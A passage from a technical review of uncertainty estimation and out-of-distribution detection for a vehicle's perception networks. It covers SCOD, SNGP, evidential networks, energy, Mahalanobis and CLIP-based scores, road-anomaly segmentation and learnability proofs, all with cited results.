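SCOD (Sketching Curvature for OoD Detection) applies the idea to the whole network. For a network with 10 million weights, the full matrix would have 10¹⁴ entries, so SCOD stores a compressed version. Yun and Azizan computed this version from 20,000 training measurements and kept 50 directions in the space of weights. Using 5,000 measurements instead made no significant difference. For each new input, SCOD calculates which weight changes would alter the output, and the score is high if the training data don't constrain those changes. SCOD needs no retraining, but it has to compute derivatives of the output for every image, which adds to the running time.

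Yun and Azizan compared SCOD with a five-member ensemble in simulation. On the racing car's laser scans, the ensemble detected unfamiliar obstacles with an AUROC of 0.997 and SCOD with 0.956. On the four-legged robot's camera images, both exceeded 0.99. The methods differed more in the size of their scores than in how they ranked inputs. SCOD's average score on unfamiliar scans was about 2.5 times its average on familiar ones, while the ensemble's scores often rose tenfold or more. When the controller's margin grew with the score, the car got stuck in 66% of runs with the ensemble and 4% with SCOD. Azizan is one of SCOD's inventors, and the tests used only a few obstacle shapes, so the comparison needs repeating elsewhere.

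### Feature collapse and distance-aware networks

In the two-feature example, the Laplace method gives a caravan a larger standard deviation than a car only if the caravan activates the second feature. If the network maps the caravan to the features (1, 0), like a car, the reported standard deviation is again 6 cm. This is feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as training inputs. Training does not penalise the network for discarding information that made no difference to the distances in its data, even if that information distinguishes a caravan from a car. Once the network has discarded the information, no calculation on the final features can recover it.

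Distance-aware networks counter this by keeping the features of different inputs apart. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which turn an input h into h + g(h). If any change in h changes g(h) by at most L times as much, with L below 1, then the distance between two inputs after the block is between 1 − L and 1 + L times the distance before it. With L = 0.5, one block can shrink a distance to no less than half, and four blocks to no less than a sixteenth.

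Spectral normalisation is a common way to limit L. During training, it scales down any weight matrix that can stretch its input by more than a chosen factor. The lower bound on distances requires L to stay below 1, but the limits used in practice are often looser. Wizgall and colleagues allowed stretch factors of up to 3 per layer, so they measured how well their networks preserved distances instead of assuming it.

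The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) combines this constraint with an output layer that approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data. The layer passes the features through several hundred or a few thousand random cosine functions, then applies the Laplace formula to the results. SNGP needs only one network and one pass per image, but the engineer has to build in the constraint before training.

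Two related methods apply to classifiers. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) learns a centre for each class and measures how far an image's features are from the nearest one. A penalty during training keeps the features sensitive to changes in the input. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) uses spectral normalisation and, after training, fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. An image counts as unfamiliar if its features lie in a region of low density. A network that estimates distance has no classes, so its builder would have to adapt either method, for example by fitting one density to all the features.

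All three methods share a weakness. The constraint relates the features to differences between pixel values, which can be a poor measure of how unfamiliar an image is to the network. Fog changes almost every pixel in an image of a car, even if the network still estimates the distance to the car correctly. A grey mattress on a grey road changes only a few pixels, though it may be an obstacle the network has never seen.

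### Evidential networks

An evidential network learns to output its epistemic uncertainty directly. For each image, it returns a distance μ and three positive numbers, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over possible means and variances. The aleatoric variance is β/(α − 1), and dividing this by ν gives the epistemic variance. The method needs only one training run and one pass per image, which makes it attractive for real-time use.

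However, the training data cannot determine how the total variance splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The likelihood term in training compares the true distances only with the combined prediction, and many values of ν can give the same combined prediction. For example, a total variance of 20 m² splits into 16 m² aleatoric and 4 m² epistemic if ν = 4, 10 m² of each if ν = 1, and 4 m² aleatoric and 16 m² epistemic if ν = ¼. All three splits fit the data equally well as long as β changes to match.

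The split therefore depends on an extra penalty, the regulariser. In the standard version it is λ|y − μ|(2ν + α), where y is the true distance and the engineer chooses λ. This penalty pushes ν down and the epistemic estimate up where errors are large. Following earlier work by Meinert, Jürgens and others, Wizgall and colleagues show that the average push is proportional to the noise even when the mean is correct. It is six times as strong in rain with 3 m of noise as in dry weather with 0.5 m. The network may thus give a high epistemic estimate in rain even if such rain is well represented in its training data. According to Jiménez and colleagues' summary of the published criticism, evidential estimates are meaningful only in relative terms.

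### A test against known uncertainty

Researchers usually judge these methods by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs, because nobody knows the true uncertainty of real data. Wizgall and colleagues instead built data for which they could calculate it. They took the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets, on subjects such as abalone, concrete and white wine, and replaced the outcomes with values generated from random functions plus noise. Because they knew how they had drawn the functions, they could calculate which ones remained plausible after any training sample. Combining the 13 datasets with three families of functions, four kinds of noise and two patterns of data coverage gave 312 tasks, each repeated ten times.

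For a squared-error loss, they define true epistemic uncertainty as

variance of the plausible values + (reported value − mean of the plausible values)².

If the plausible distances to a caravan have a mean of 25 m and a standard deviation of 3 m, and the network reports 40 m, the expected squared error is 9 + 225 = 234 m², which corresponds to an error of about 15 m. The second term accounts for cases where five ensemble members agree on a wrong distance.

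The benchmark covered 17 methods. The rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, compared with 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The best two methods for both kinds of uncertainty were a version of SNGP with an added noise output and a Gaussian process that models the noise with a second process. The worst two for epistemic uncertainty were an evidential network and DEUP, which trains a second network to predict the errors of the first. Every method's estimates correlated better with the variance of the plausible values than with the full epistemic uncertainty, which confirms that current estimates largely miss bias. The rankings were fairly stable across datasets, types of noise and families of functions, although methods did somewhat better when the functions matched their assumptions.

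In the benchmark, the true noise and the true variance of the plausible values had a correlation of 0.42, because noisy data also leave the function less certain. A similar correlation between a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates is therefore not a fault. Ensembles, SNGP and the Laplace method were close to this value, while one evidential method based on decision trees reached 1.00, so its two estimates gave the same ranking. But if the true epistemic uncertainty includes bias, its correlation with the noise is lower, and the estimates from nearly all methods are too strongly correlated. A low correlation does not prove that the estimates are good, since a method can produce two unrelated outputs that are both wrong.

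A separate experiment tested whether methods that detect OOD inputs well also estimate epistemic uncertainty well. The researchers trained the methods on white wines, then used their epistemic uncertainty to distinguish red wines from white wines not seen in training. In the first version, most red wines were far from the training data. In the second, the researchers selected red and white wines that were equally far from it.

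| Method | Correlation of aleatoric and epistemic estimates | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, equal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, 10 members | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| SNGP with noise output | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

On all wines, the best methods did no better than a plain measure of distance from the training data, which also scored 0.98. At equal distance, the red wines differed from the whites only in their combinations of features, and the ensemble did best. A classifier trained on labelled red and white wines reached 0.95, so the difference was detectable. In the tasks where the researchers could calculate the true epistemic uncertainty exactly, however, that uncertainty had an AUROC of only 0.64, so even a perfect estimate of it would have been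 a poor detector there. The equal-distance version had only 134 wines of each colour on average, and it covers a single kind of shift.

For a vehicle, this suggests that SNGP may miss an object made of familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement, such as a caravan on its side, and that an ensemble is less likely to miss it. But the benchmark contains no images, its training samples had only 336 to 4,771 rows, and its neural networks had at most four residual blocks. It did not include DUQ or DDU. Because it compares rankings, it also does not show whether an uncertainty of 5 m corresponds to errors of 5 m.

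Some of its practical advice should carry over. Spectral normalisation raised the Laplace method's correlation with true epistemic uncertainty by about 0.1, and it improved tracking of the variance of the plausible values more in deeper networks. It did not help ensembles or dropout, whose estimates come from disagreement between predictions. Leaving the noise estimate out of the OOD score also helps, since adding it cut the Laplace method's AUROC on all wines from 0.98 to 0.74, even with spectral normalisation.

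### Why larger networks can report less uncertainty

Fellaji and Pennerath found that measured epistemic uncertainty can fall as networks get larger. It should rise, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways, so members of an ensemble should disagree more on new inputs. They trained ensembles of ten networks, and single networks with dropout, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and varied the width of the networks and the number of training images. On the digits, epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks became wider. On CIFAR-10, it was low for wide networks with few training images, where theory predicts a peak. Measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem, because for a given training set the larger networks were usually more accurate.

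The effect on OOD detection depended on the size of the network and the number of training images. Wide networks trained on many CIFAR-10 images detected unfamiliar pictures well. Wide networks trained on few images did worse than chance, because they were on average less uncertain about pictures of house numbers, which they had never seen, than about familiar kinds of photograph. Small networks trained on many images also did worse than chance, and Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain why.

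Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers a possible explanation for the shrinking uncertainty. If the predictions of single networks for a caravan scatter by 5.8 m, the averages of 25 such networks scatter by 5.8/√25, or about 1.2 m. A wide network may perform a similar averaging internally, which would make the predictions of several wide networks scatter less too. Kirsch demonstrated the effect with explicit groups of networks, and in one test on CIFAR-10, OOD detection slowly worsened as the groups grew. For single wide networks, the explanation is a hypothesis, and Kirsch notes that other explanations might fit.

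In Kirsch's own tests on handwritten digits, uncertainty also fell as networks got wider, but OOD detection improved slightly. The ranking of inputs by uncertainty can therefore stay useful even when the values shrink. Smaller values can still change what a controller does if it uses them directly. Suppose a team switches to wider networks, and the standard deviation for the caravan drops from 5.8 to 1.2 m while the mean stays at 22 m. At 10 m/s, a controller that subtracts one standard deviation now acts on 20.8 m instead of 16.2 m and no longer brakes. After any change to the network, the team has to compare the new uncertainties with measured errors again.

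### Matching the method to the vehicle

The vehicle processes 10 images a second, so it has 100 ms for each. If one pass takes 15 ms, five ensemble members run in sequence take 75 ms, but ten take 150 ms and therefore need parallel hardware.

| What the builder can do | Method to try first | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Train several networks and run them in time | Deep ensemble of five to ten members | Five to ten passes |
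| Design and train one network | SNGP, or last-layer Laplace with spectral normalisation | One pass and a small calculation |
| Open a finished network and use its training images, but not retrain it | Last-layer Laplace or SCOD | One pass, plus derivatives for SCOD |
| Use a finished network that already has dropout | Monte Carlo dropout | About 30 to 128 passes, fewer layers if dropout comes late |

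If a supplier delivers the network as a sealed component that returns only distances, none of these methods works, and the builder needs a separate monitor for the images. An evidential network is fast, but its result depends so heavily on the penalty that it is hard to recommend as the only source of epistemic uncertainty.

If an ensemble is too slow to run on every image, the vehicle can run one member all the time and the others on every fifth image. An ensemble that is uncertain about a caravan in one image will usually be uncertain about it in the next, so checking less often mainly delays the warning. The delay can be up to 0.4 s, during which a vehicle moving at 18 m/s travels 7.2 m, and the braking distance has to allow for that.

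An engineer who can retrain the system can also test the chosen method before the vehicle meets an unknown object. The engineer removes one kind of obstacle, such as trucks, from the training data, retrains the system, and compares the reported uncertainty on trucks with the measured error. If the system places trucks 15 m too far away but reports an uncertainty of 0.2 m, the controller cannot base a safety margin on the reported uncertainty.

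## Scoring unfamiliar inputs, and why the scores fail

Engineers can test how a system copes with trucks by leaving them out of the training data, but they cannot do this for every object that might lie on a road. The vehicle also has to recognise unfamiliar images as they arrive. Most methods for this compute an out-of-distribution (OOD) score from the internal quantities of a trained classifier, and many need neither retraining nor examples of unfamiliar images.

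Suppose the vehicle has a second network that sorts objects in its lane into cars, trucks and pedestrians. For each image, this network first computes a list of features h. From these it computes one number per class, called a logit, which is larger the better the image fits the class. The softmax function turns the logits o₁, o₂, … into probabilities:

p_c = exp(o_c) / Σ exp(o_k).

An OOD score can use the logits, the features or both.

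### Five scores

The simplest score is 1 − max p_c, where p_c is the softmax probability of class c. It is high when the classifier spreads probability over several classes.

Its weakness is that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If a car produces the logits (10, 3, 1) and an overturned caravan produces (4, −3, −5), the highest probability is 0.999 in both cases. The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits:

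E = −log Σ exp(o_c).

The car's energy is −10 and the caravan's is −4, so the caravan now looks less familiar. In a real example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead. The engineer calculates the average features μ_c of each class in the training data and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features usually vary around these averages. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

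min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Suppose two independent features of cars have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. An image that differs from the average car by 3 in the first feature scores 1, but one that differs by 3 in the second scores 36, because cars rarely vary that much in it.

The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines it as the distance from h to the k-th closest feature list in the training data. With k = 10, for example, a few odd training images near the caravan would not make it look familiar.

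Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, noticed that some unfamiliar images stand out in the features but not in the logits, and others the other way round. Their method, virtual-logit matching, combines both. Training features vary mainly along a limited number of directions, and ViM measures the length r of the part of h that lies outside those directions. *In or Out?* (2023) sets out the remaining steps. A constant α, the sum of the largest logits of all training images divided by the sum of their r, puts r on the same scale as the logits. The product αr then serves as the logit of an invented class for unfamiliar images, and the score is the probability of that class:

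exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σ exp(o_c)).

If the largest logit averages 10 in training and r averages 2, α is 5. The car with an energy of −10 and an r of 2 scores 0.5, so the threshold has to be above 0.5. The score rises to 0.993 if r increases to 3, and to 0.998 if r stays at 2 but the energy increases to −4, as for the caravan.

| Score | Uses | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (one minus it) | Logits | The classifier is undecided between known classes |
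| Energy | Logits | The image fits none of the known classes strongly |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | The features are far from every class average, relative to the usual variation |
| Nearest neighbours | Features | Few training images have similar features |
| ViM | Both | The features vary in unusual directions, or the image fits no class strongly |

None of these scores is the probability that the image comes from a different distribution than the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this mismatch causes errors that refining the scores cannot remove.

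### Dogs with the features of cats

Li and colleagues trained a classifier on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then used Mahalanobis distance to try to detect images of dogs, a class absent from the training data. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The classifier could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs. This is the feature collapse that distance-aware networks are designed to prevent.

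The logits don't help here because the network computes them from the same features. In a second test, a small network trained only on cars and trucks confidently classified dogs as trucks. Its confidence scores for the dogs covered the same range as its scores for real trucks.

To find out how much information the features of larger networks contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell the features of ImageNet photographs from those of unfamiliar photographs. The oracle learns from labeled examples of both, which a real detector never has, so its AUROC on new images indicates the best that any feature-based score could achieve. They call 1 minus this AUROC the irreducible error.

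They did this for four networks and three collections of unfamiliar photographs. Textures shows surfaces such as striped cloth, iNaturalist shows wildlife and plants, and ImageNet-OOD shows objects that belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes but often resemble them. On the difficult collections, even the oracle could not clearly separate familiar from unfamiliar photographs.

A score could in principle outperform the oracle, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. If the features of unfamiliar images surrounded those of familiar ones, the Mahalanobis distance could separate them where the oracle could not. But in a comparison of networks of different sizes, the oracle consistently outperformed the best of six standard scores.

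### Too many features

The features often contain the information needed to detect an unfamiliar object, but the Mahalanobis distance adds up the deviations in all the features, most of which are irrelevant to any particular object. Suppose the features are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a caravan differs from a car by 5 in a single feature. This adds 25 to its squared distance. With 10 features, the squared distances of ordinary cars vary with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the caravan stands out. With 1,000 features, the standard deviation is about 45 and the AUROC falls to about 0.65.

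Li and colleagues measured this effect by restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the directions in feature space that worked best for each collection of unfamiliar images. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For vision transformers, one of the two types of network they tested, irrelevant features explained nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

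An engineer can't use this trick on the road, because choosing the directions requires examples of the unfamiliar objects. The best directions also differ between kinds of object. The 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that collection but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. ViM is designed to find informative directions from the familiar data alone, but with vision transformers it did about as well as the plain Mahalanobis distance or worse.

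### Uncertain about the label

Logit-based scores measure how hard it is to choose between the known classes, which can be hard even for a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, such as a keyboard and a mouse on a desk. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs. The networks were much less certain about them than about other familiar photographs, and logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On a road, a pedestrian in front of a parked truck could look unfamiliar for the same reason.

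The opposite error is more dangerous. The networks were as confident on the "striped" photographs in Textures as on familiar images, so the scores did no better than chance there. Li and colleagues then tested four logit-based scores on 14 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, using all three collections of unfamiliar images. The maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and a monitor with that error rate would accept roughly two of every three unfamiliar images. The other three scores, including energy, also averaged more than 60%.

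### Why exact epistemic uncertainty would not be enough

Many researchers regard epistemic uncertainty as the principled basis for OOD detection, since it should grow as inputs get further from the training data. Li and colleagues object that even a perfect estimate of it would fail. Epistemic uncertainty depends on the posterior, the range of network weights that remain plausible after training, and this range narrows as the amount of familiar data grows. With unlimited familiar data, only one setting of the weights remains plausible, so epistemic uncertainty is zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones such as caravans.

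They tested this on a small scale by taking features from a network trained on ImageNet and training only a last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. They estimated the posterior with the Laplace approximation. As they added training images, the posterior contracted and OOD detection got worse, until it was nearly as poor as an ordinary network's with no estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

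The two-feature distance network from the discussion of the Laplace approximation behaves the same way. With 100,000 training images instead of 1,000, its standard deviation for a car would fall from 6 cm to 6 mm. A caravan that the network maps to the same features would also get 6 mm, although the additional images provide no information about caravans.

But if the caravan activates the second feature, its standard deviation stays at 10 m however many cars the network has seen. The epistemic uncertainty for an unfamiliar object disappears only if the object relies on features that familiar images also use. How often this happens depends on the network, so the argument shows that epistemic uncertainty isn't guaranteed to detect unfamiliar objects, but not that it is useless in practice. Even exact epistemic uncertainty was a poor detector in Wizgall and colleagues' equal-distance wine test,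 which also suggests that there is no such guarantee.

### Training with unfamiliar examples

If familiar data cannot teach a network what is unfamiliar, an obvious remedy is to add other data. In outlier exposure, the network trains on its usual images and also on a collection of outliers, for which it should give every class the same probability. With ℓ as the usual classification loss, the total loss is

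average ℓ on familiar images + α × average ℓ between the outlier predictions and equal probabilities.

Training then penalises the network for giving an outlier a 99.9% probability of being a car. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a variant that uses the energy instead, penalising the network when an outlier's energy falls below a chosen level.

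Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the standard way and another with outlier exposure. The second was better at detecting new kinds of object in most datasets, though not handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also classified familiar photographs less accurately, and its accuracy was more than 10% lower under covariate shift, such as blur, snow or fog. Training a driving network with outliers to make it cautious about unfamiliar objects, such as mattresses, may therefore make it worse at recognising cars in fog.

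Another option is to add a class for everything unknown. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "unknown" class. The classifier put bottles and cans in the unknown class, since they resemble cups, but it did not reliably put hamsters and mice there, since they are closer to porcupines. The extra class works if its examples resemble what the vehicle will meet, but its builders can't know in advance what that will be.

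Combining scores helps only if the scores fail on different images. Two combined scores, ViM and a simple sum of the Mahalanobis and softmax scores, often improved detection on Textures but had no consistent advantage over the single scores on iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD.

### Larger models and more data

Larger networks with more varied pretraining learn more features, including some that happen to distinguish unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-OOD, using the largest logit as the score. ResNet-18, a small network, had an FPR@95 of 84.6%. ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data, had an FPR@95 of 44.8%.

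The improvement is slow. Even for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest of the 12 networks compared, the oracle left an irreducible error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, meaning it misranked more than one in 20 pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar photograph. The standard scores did considerably worse, mostly because of irrelevant features. Newer networks may have a smaller irreducible error.

Across 54 networks, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet were generally better at OOD detection. Above an accuracy of about 75%, the pretraining data mattered more. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, did much better on ImageNet-OOD than others of similar accuracy. But the images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already seen such objects, and the test is a misleading measure of how well they detect unknown ones. This pretraining would still help the vehicle,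 because a network that has seen many caravans is more likely to have features for them.

### What the scores can still do

Li and colleagues call the approach fundamentally flawed, and it is flawed as a way to get a guarantee. A vehicle can still benefit from a score that fails on some inputs if the score catches enough of the inputs that would cause an accident. Mistaking a dog for a cat doesn't matter to a braking controller that brakes for both, but mistaking a mattress for clear road is dangerous. The same mechanism can cause both errors, so the builder has to test for the dangerous one specifically. Labelling an ambiguous but familiar image as unfamiliar is also less wasteful if the classifier tends to be wrong about such images.

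Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, measured both uses on a simulated lunar vehicle. Its classifier had learned to distinguish types of terrain, such as smooth ground and crater edges. The unfamiliar images contained astronauts and human-made obstacles. The table gives the AUROC for separating correctly classified images from misclassified ones, and from unfamiliar ones. The last column shows how many correctly classified images a monitor would reject at a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar images. This is the reverse of FPR@95, which fixes the share of familiar images that the monitor accepts.

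| Score | Time per image | AUROC, misclassified | AUROC, unfamiliar | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.1 ms | 0.91 | 0.76 | 100% |
| Energy | 0.2 ms | 0.90 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Ensemble | 41 ms | 0.93 | 0.79 | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72 ms | 0.80 | 0.81 | 58% |
| Nearest neighbours | 28 ms | 0.83 | 0.87 | 37% |
| Pohland and Tomlin's score | 30 ms | 0.88 | 0.99 | 8% |

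The logit-based scores and the ensemble were best at finding the classifier's mistakes, and the nearest-neighbour score was the best of the established methods at finding unfamiliar images. A vehicle may therefore need two scores. The softmax score adds almost no computation, but many unfamiliar images had the highest possible confidence, so catching 95% of them meant rejecting every image.

Pohland and Tomlin's own score uses a separate network that compresses and rebuilds each image. It trains on the same images as the classifier, so an image it rebuilds poorly is probably unfamiliar. They multiply the classifier's confidence by an estimated probability that the image is in-distribution, which is close to the quantity that Li and colleagues say a detector should estimate. But the result of 0.99 comes from a single simulated environment, and the astronauts looked very different from lunar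 terrain. A network can also rebuild images unlike any in its training data, as a diffusion model did with textures in Li and colleagues' tests.

Even an imperfect score changed how the vehicle drove. Without one, it collided in 70% of 50 trials. Backing up and turning away whenever the score for the whole image was poor reduced collisions to 4%, but the vehicle ran out of time in 90% of trials. Scores for separate regions of the image let it plan paths around unfamiliar objects. With both kinds of score, it reached its goal in every trial and collided in 4%.

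### Comparing images with words

The most successful recent scores bring in knowledge from outside the classifier's own training data. CLIP is a network pretrained on images and their captions, and it places an image close to the words that describe it. An engineer can compare an image with the names of the known classes and also with thousands of other words, called negative labels. A picture of a mattress should match "mattress" better than "car", "truck" or "pedestrian". If s(w) is the similarity between the image and word w, suitably scaled, the unfamiliarity score is

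Σ exp(s(w)) over the negative labels / Σ exp(s(w)) over all the words.

The negative labels must not describe known objects. If "truck" is a known class and "lorry" is a negative label, every truck looks unfamiliar. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from 12,000 words of all kinds and subtracts an estimate of what words like "lorry" contribute to the score.

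With ImageNet as the familiar data, their average FPR@95 over four collections of unfamiliar images was 22.4%. Older scores applied to a fine-tuned CLIP network averaged 39.9% for energy, 42.2% for nearest neighbours, 50.2% for ViM and 69.6% for maximum softmax probability. CLIP's broad pretraining alone does not explain this advantage, because the Mahalanobis distance on CLIP without fine-tuning had an FPR@95 of 98.9%.

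Results varied widely around the 22.4% average. Peng and colleagues' method accepted only 1.8% of the iNaturalist images but 38.7% of the textures. The results also depended heavily on the choice of words. When Peng and colleagues drew the words from a list of common English words instead of WordNet, a large lexical database, the method accepted 54.9% of the iNaturalist images, probably because the common words include few names of species. The method therefore needs someone to supply suitable words, much as the extra class needs suitable examples, though listing 12,000 words is far easier than photographing 12,000 kinds of object.

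Covariate shift can also make detection worse. When the familiar images came from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard to classify, the average FPR@95 rose to 38.7%. With artistic renditions of familiar objects, it fell to 18.4%. The four collections of unfamiliar images are mostly quite unlike ImageNet, so the 22.4% does not indicate the rate for unfamiliar objects that closely resemble familiar ones.

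### Unfamiliar objects on the road

A score for a whole image is of limited use on a road, where a mattress may fill 1% of the picture, so road-anomaly methods score every pixel. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines CLIP with a network that divides street scenes into 19 known categories. A pixel counts as anomalous if it fits none of them well. The score gives a weight of 0.7 to the network's confidence and 0.3 to two comparisons with the category names. The network trains first on ordinary street scenes and then on outliers, so the method also includes a form of outlier exposure.

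The next table shows their results on three collections of road images. The first three columns give the share of normal pixels that each method flags when it catches 95% of the anomalous pixels. The last two give an F1 score for whole objects, which is high only if a method finds most of the objects and most of its detections are correct.

| Method | RoadAnomaly | Anomaly21 | Obstacle21 | F1, Anomaly21 | F1, Obstacle21 |
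|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 71.4% | 72.0% | 16.6% | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 81.1% | 87.0% | 13.1% | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Maximised entropy, with outliers | 31.8% | 15.0% | 0.8% | 28.7 | 48.5 |
| Mask2Anomaly, without CLIP | 13.2% | 14.6% | 0.2% | 48.6 | 69.8 |
| He and colleagues | 12.9% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 48.7 | 70.1 |

The two classic scores are close to useless for finding whole objects. Methods designed for road scenes are far better, and training with outliers appears to help a lot, probably because the outliers and the test objects are both everyday things. CLIP mainly reduces false alarms on background such as trees and sky. He and colleagues built their method on Mask2Anomaly's network, and adding CLIP raised the F1 score over Mask2Anomaly's by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

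Pixel-level scores can make a method look better than it is. In an image with 2 million pixels, 0.6% is 12,000 pixels, enough to cover a square 110 pixels wide. Large objects also account for most of the pixels, so a method can detect 95% of anomalous pixels and still miss several small objects. An F1 score of 70.1 out of 100 is far from reliable, but it may understate how useful the method is to a driver, because the score requires a detection to match the object's outline fairly closely, and a vehicle can brake with only a rough outline.

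Results from different papers are also hard to compare. On Lost & Found, a collection of small objects on roads, He and colleagues report that the maximum softmax probability flagged 44.8% of normal pixels. *OoDDINO* (2025) lists 10.4% for a score of the same name on the same collection, and 0.06% for its own method. The two papers must have used different networks or different images, so a builder can't use either softmax figure to predict the rate for the vehicle's own network.

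Restricting the search to the road removes many irrelevant alarms. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, outline the road as a polygon and look for gaps in it that the segmentation network's output does not account for. They then use CLIP to discard gaps that look like something familiar. A strange object on a balcony leaves no gap in the road, so the method ignores it, in line with the idea that a detector has to catch only what matters. The method needs no retraining and no unfamiliar examples, and they report consistently strong results on three public benchmarks.

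Much of this progress can disappear on other roads. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) applied several methods trained on German streets to Indian road scenes, and all of them produced many false alarms, especially at night. The Indian roads were themselves unfamiliar, so a correct OOD detector might well flag them, but a vehicle that stops for every unfamiliar road surface has little practical use.

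Speed is another constraint. On a graphics card released in 2020, He and colleagues' method processed 6.7 images a second, compared with 8.3 for the version without CLIP. At 18 m/s, the vehicle travels 2.7 m while the method processes one image. The vehicle's camera delivers 10 images a second, so the builder needs faster hardware or has to skip images and allow for the extra distance travelled.

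## What can be proved about detecting unfamiliar inputs

A benchmark shows how well a score detects the unfamiliar images in that benchmark, but the vehicle will meet others. Proving that a detector works on every unfamiliar object requires assumptions about what those objects look like. Several sets of assumptions allow such a proof, and a builder who trusts a detector is relying on something like them.

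### The learning problem

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, set up the problem as follows. A learner receives n familiar images and no unfamiliar ones, and has to produce a detector that accepts or rejects each new image. Later, a share α of the images comes from an OOD source. The learner knows neither α nor the source. Leaving aside the sorting of familiar images into classes, the detector's error rate is

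R = (1 − α)·R_in + α·R_out,

where R_in is the share of familiar images it rejects and R_out is the share of unfamiliar images it accepts.

A definition of learnability also needs a set of permitted pairs of ID and OOD distributions. Detection is learnable if one learning method gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error rate its class of detectors allows as the number of training images, n, grows, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair. Ordinary supervised learning has guarantees of this kind for any distribution, because the training and test images come from the same one. Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection has no such universal guarantee.

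They start from a necessary condition. For every permitted pair and every α from 0 up to but not including 1, the class of detectors must satisfy

lowest R = (1 − α)·lowest R_in + α·lowest R_out.

The left side is the error of the best single detector. The right side uses the errors of two detectors, one chosen only for its performance on familiar images and the other only for its performance on unfamiliar ones. The condition therefore requires that a single detector can match the first on familiar images and the second on unfamiliar ones.

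### Why overlap makes detection unlearnable

Thick fog can make an image plain grey, whatever is on the road. Suppose 10% of familiar images and 20% of unfamiliar ones are plain grey. A detector that accepts everything has an R_in of 0, and one that rejects everything has an R_out of 0, so the right side of the condition is 0. But any single detector must either accept or reject grey images. Accepting them adds 0.2α to its error rate, and rejecting them adds 0.1(1 − α). Both are above 0 when α is between 0 and 1, so the condition fails.

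More training images don't help the learner decide whether to accept grey images, because familiar images carry no information about α. Accepting them is better if α is below 1/3, and rejecting them is better if it is above 1/3. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that overlap need not prevent learning if α is known in advance. The learner can then make the better choice, though the detector still makes errors on grey images. Radar could help the vehicle more here than training could, because it might distinguish scenes that look identical to the camera.

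### Gaps between the training images

Detection can be unlearnable even if no image can be both familiar and unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues prove this for any class of detectors that has a finite VC dimension, can reject any given image and can accept infinitely many. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is and is generally finite for a neural network of fixed size. A finite VC dimension is normally enough for learnability in supervised learning.

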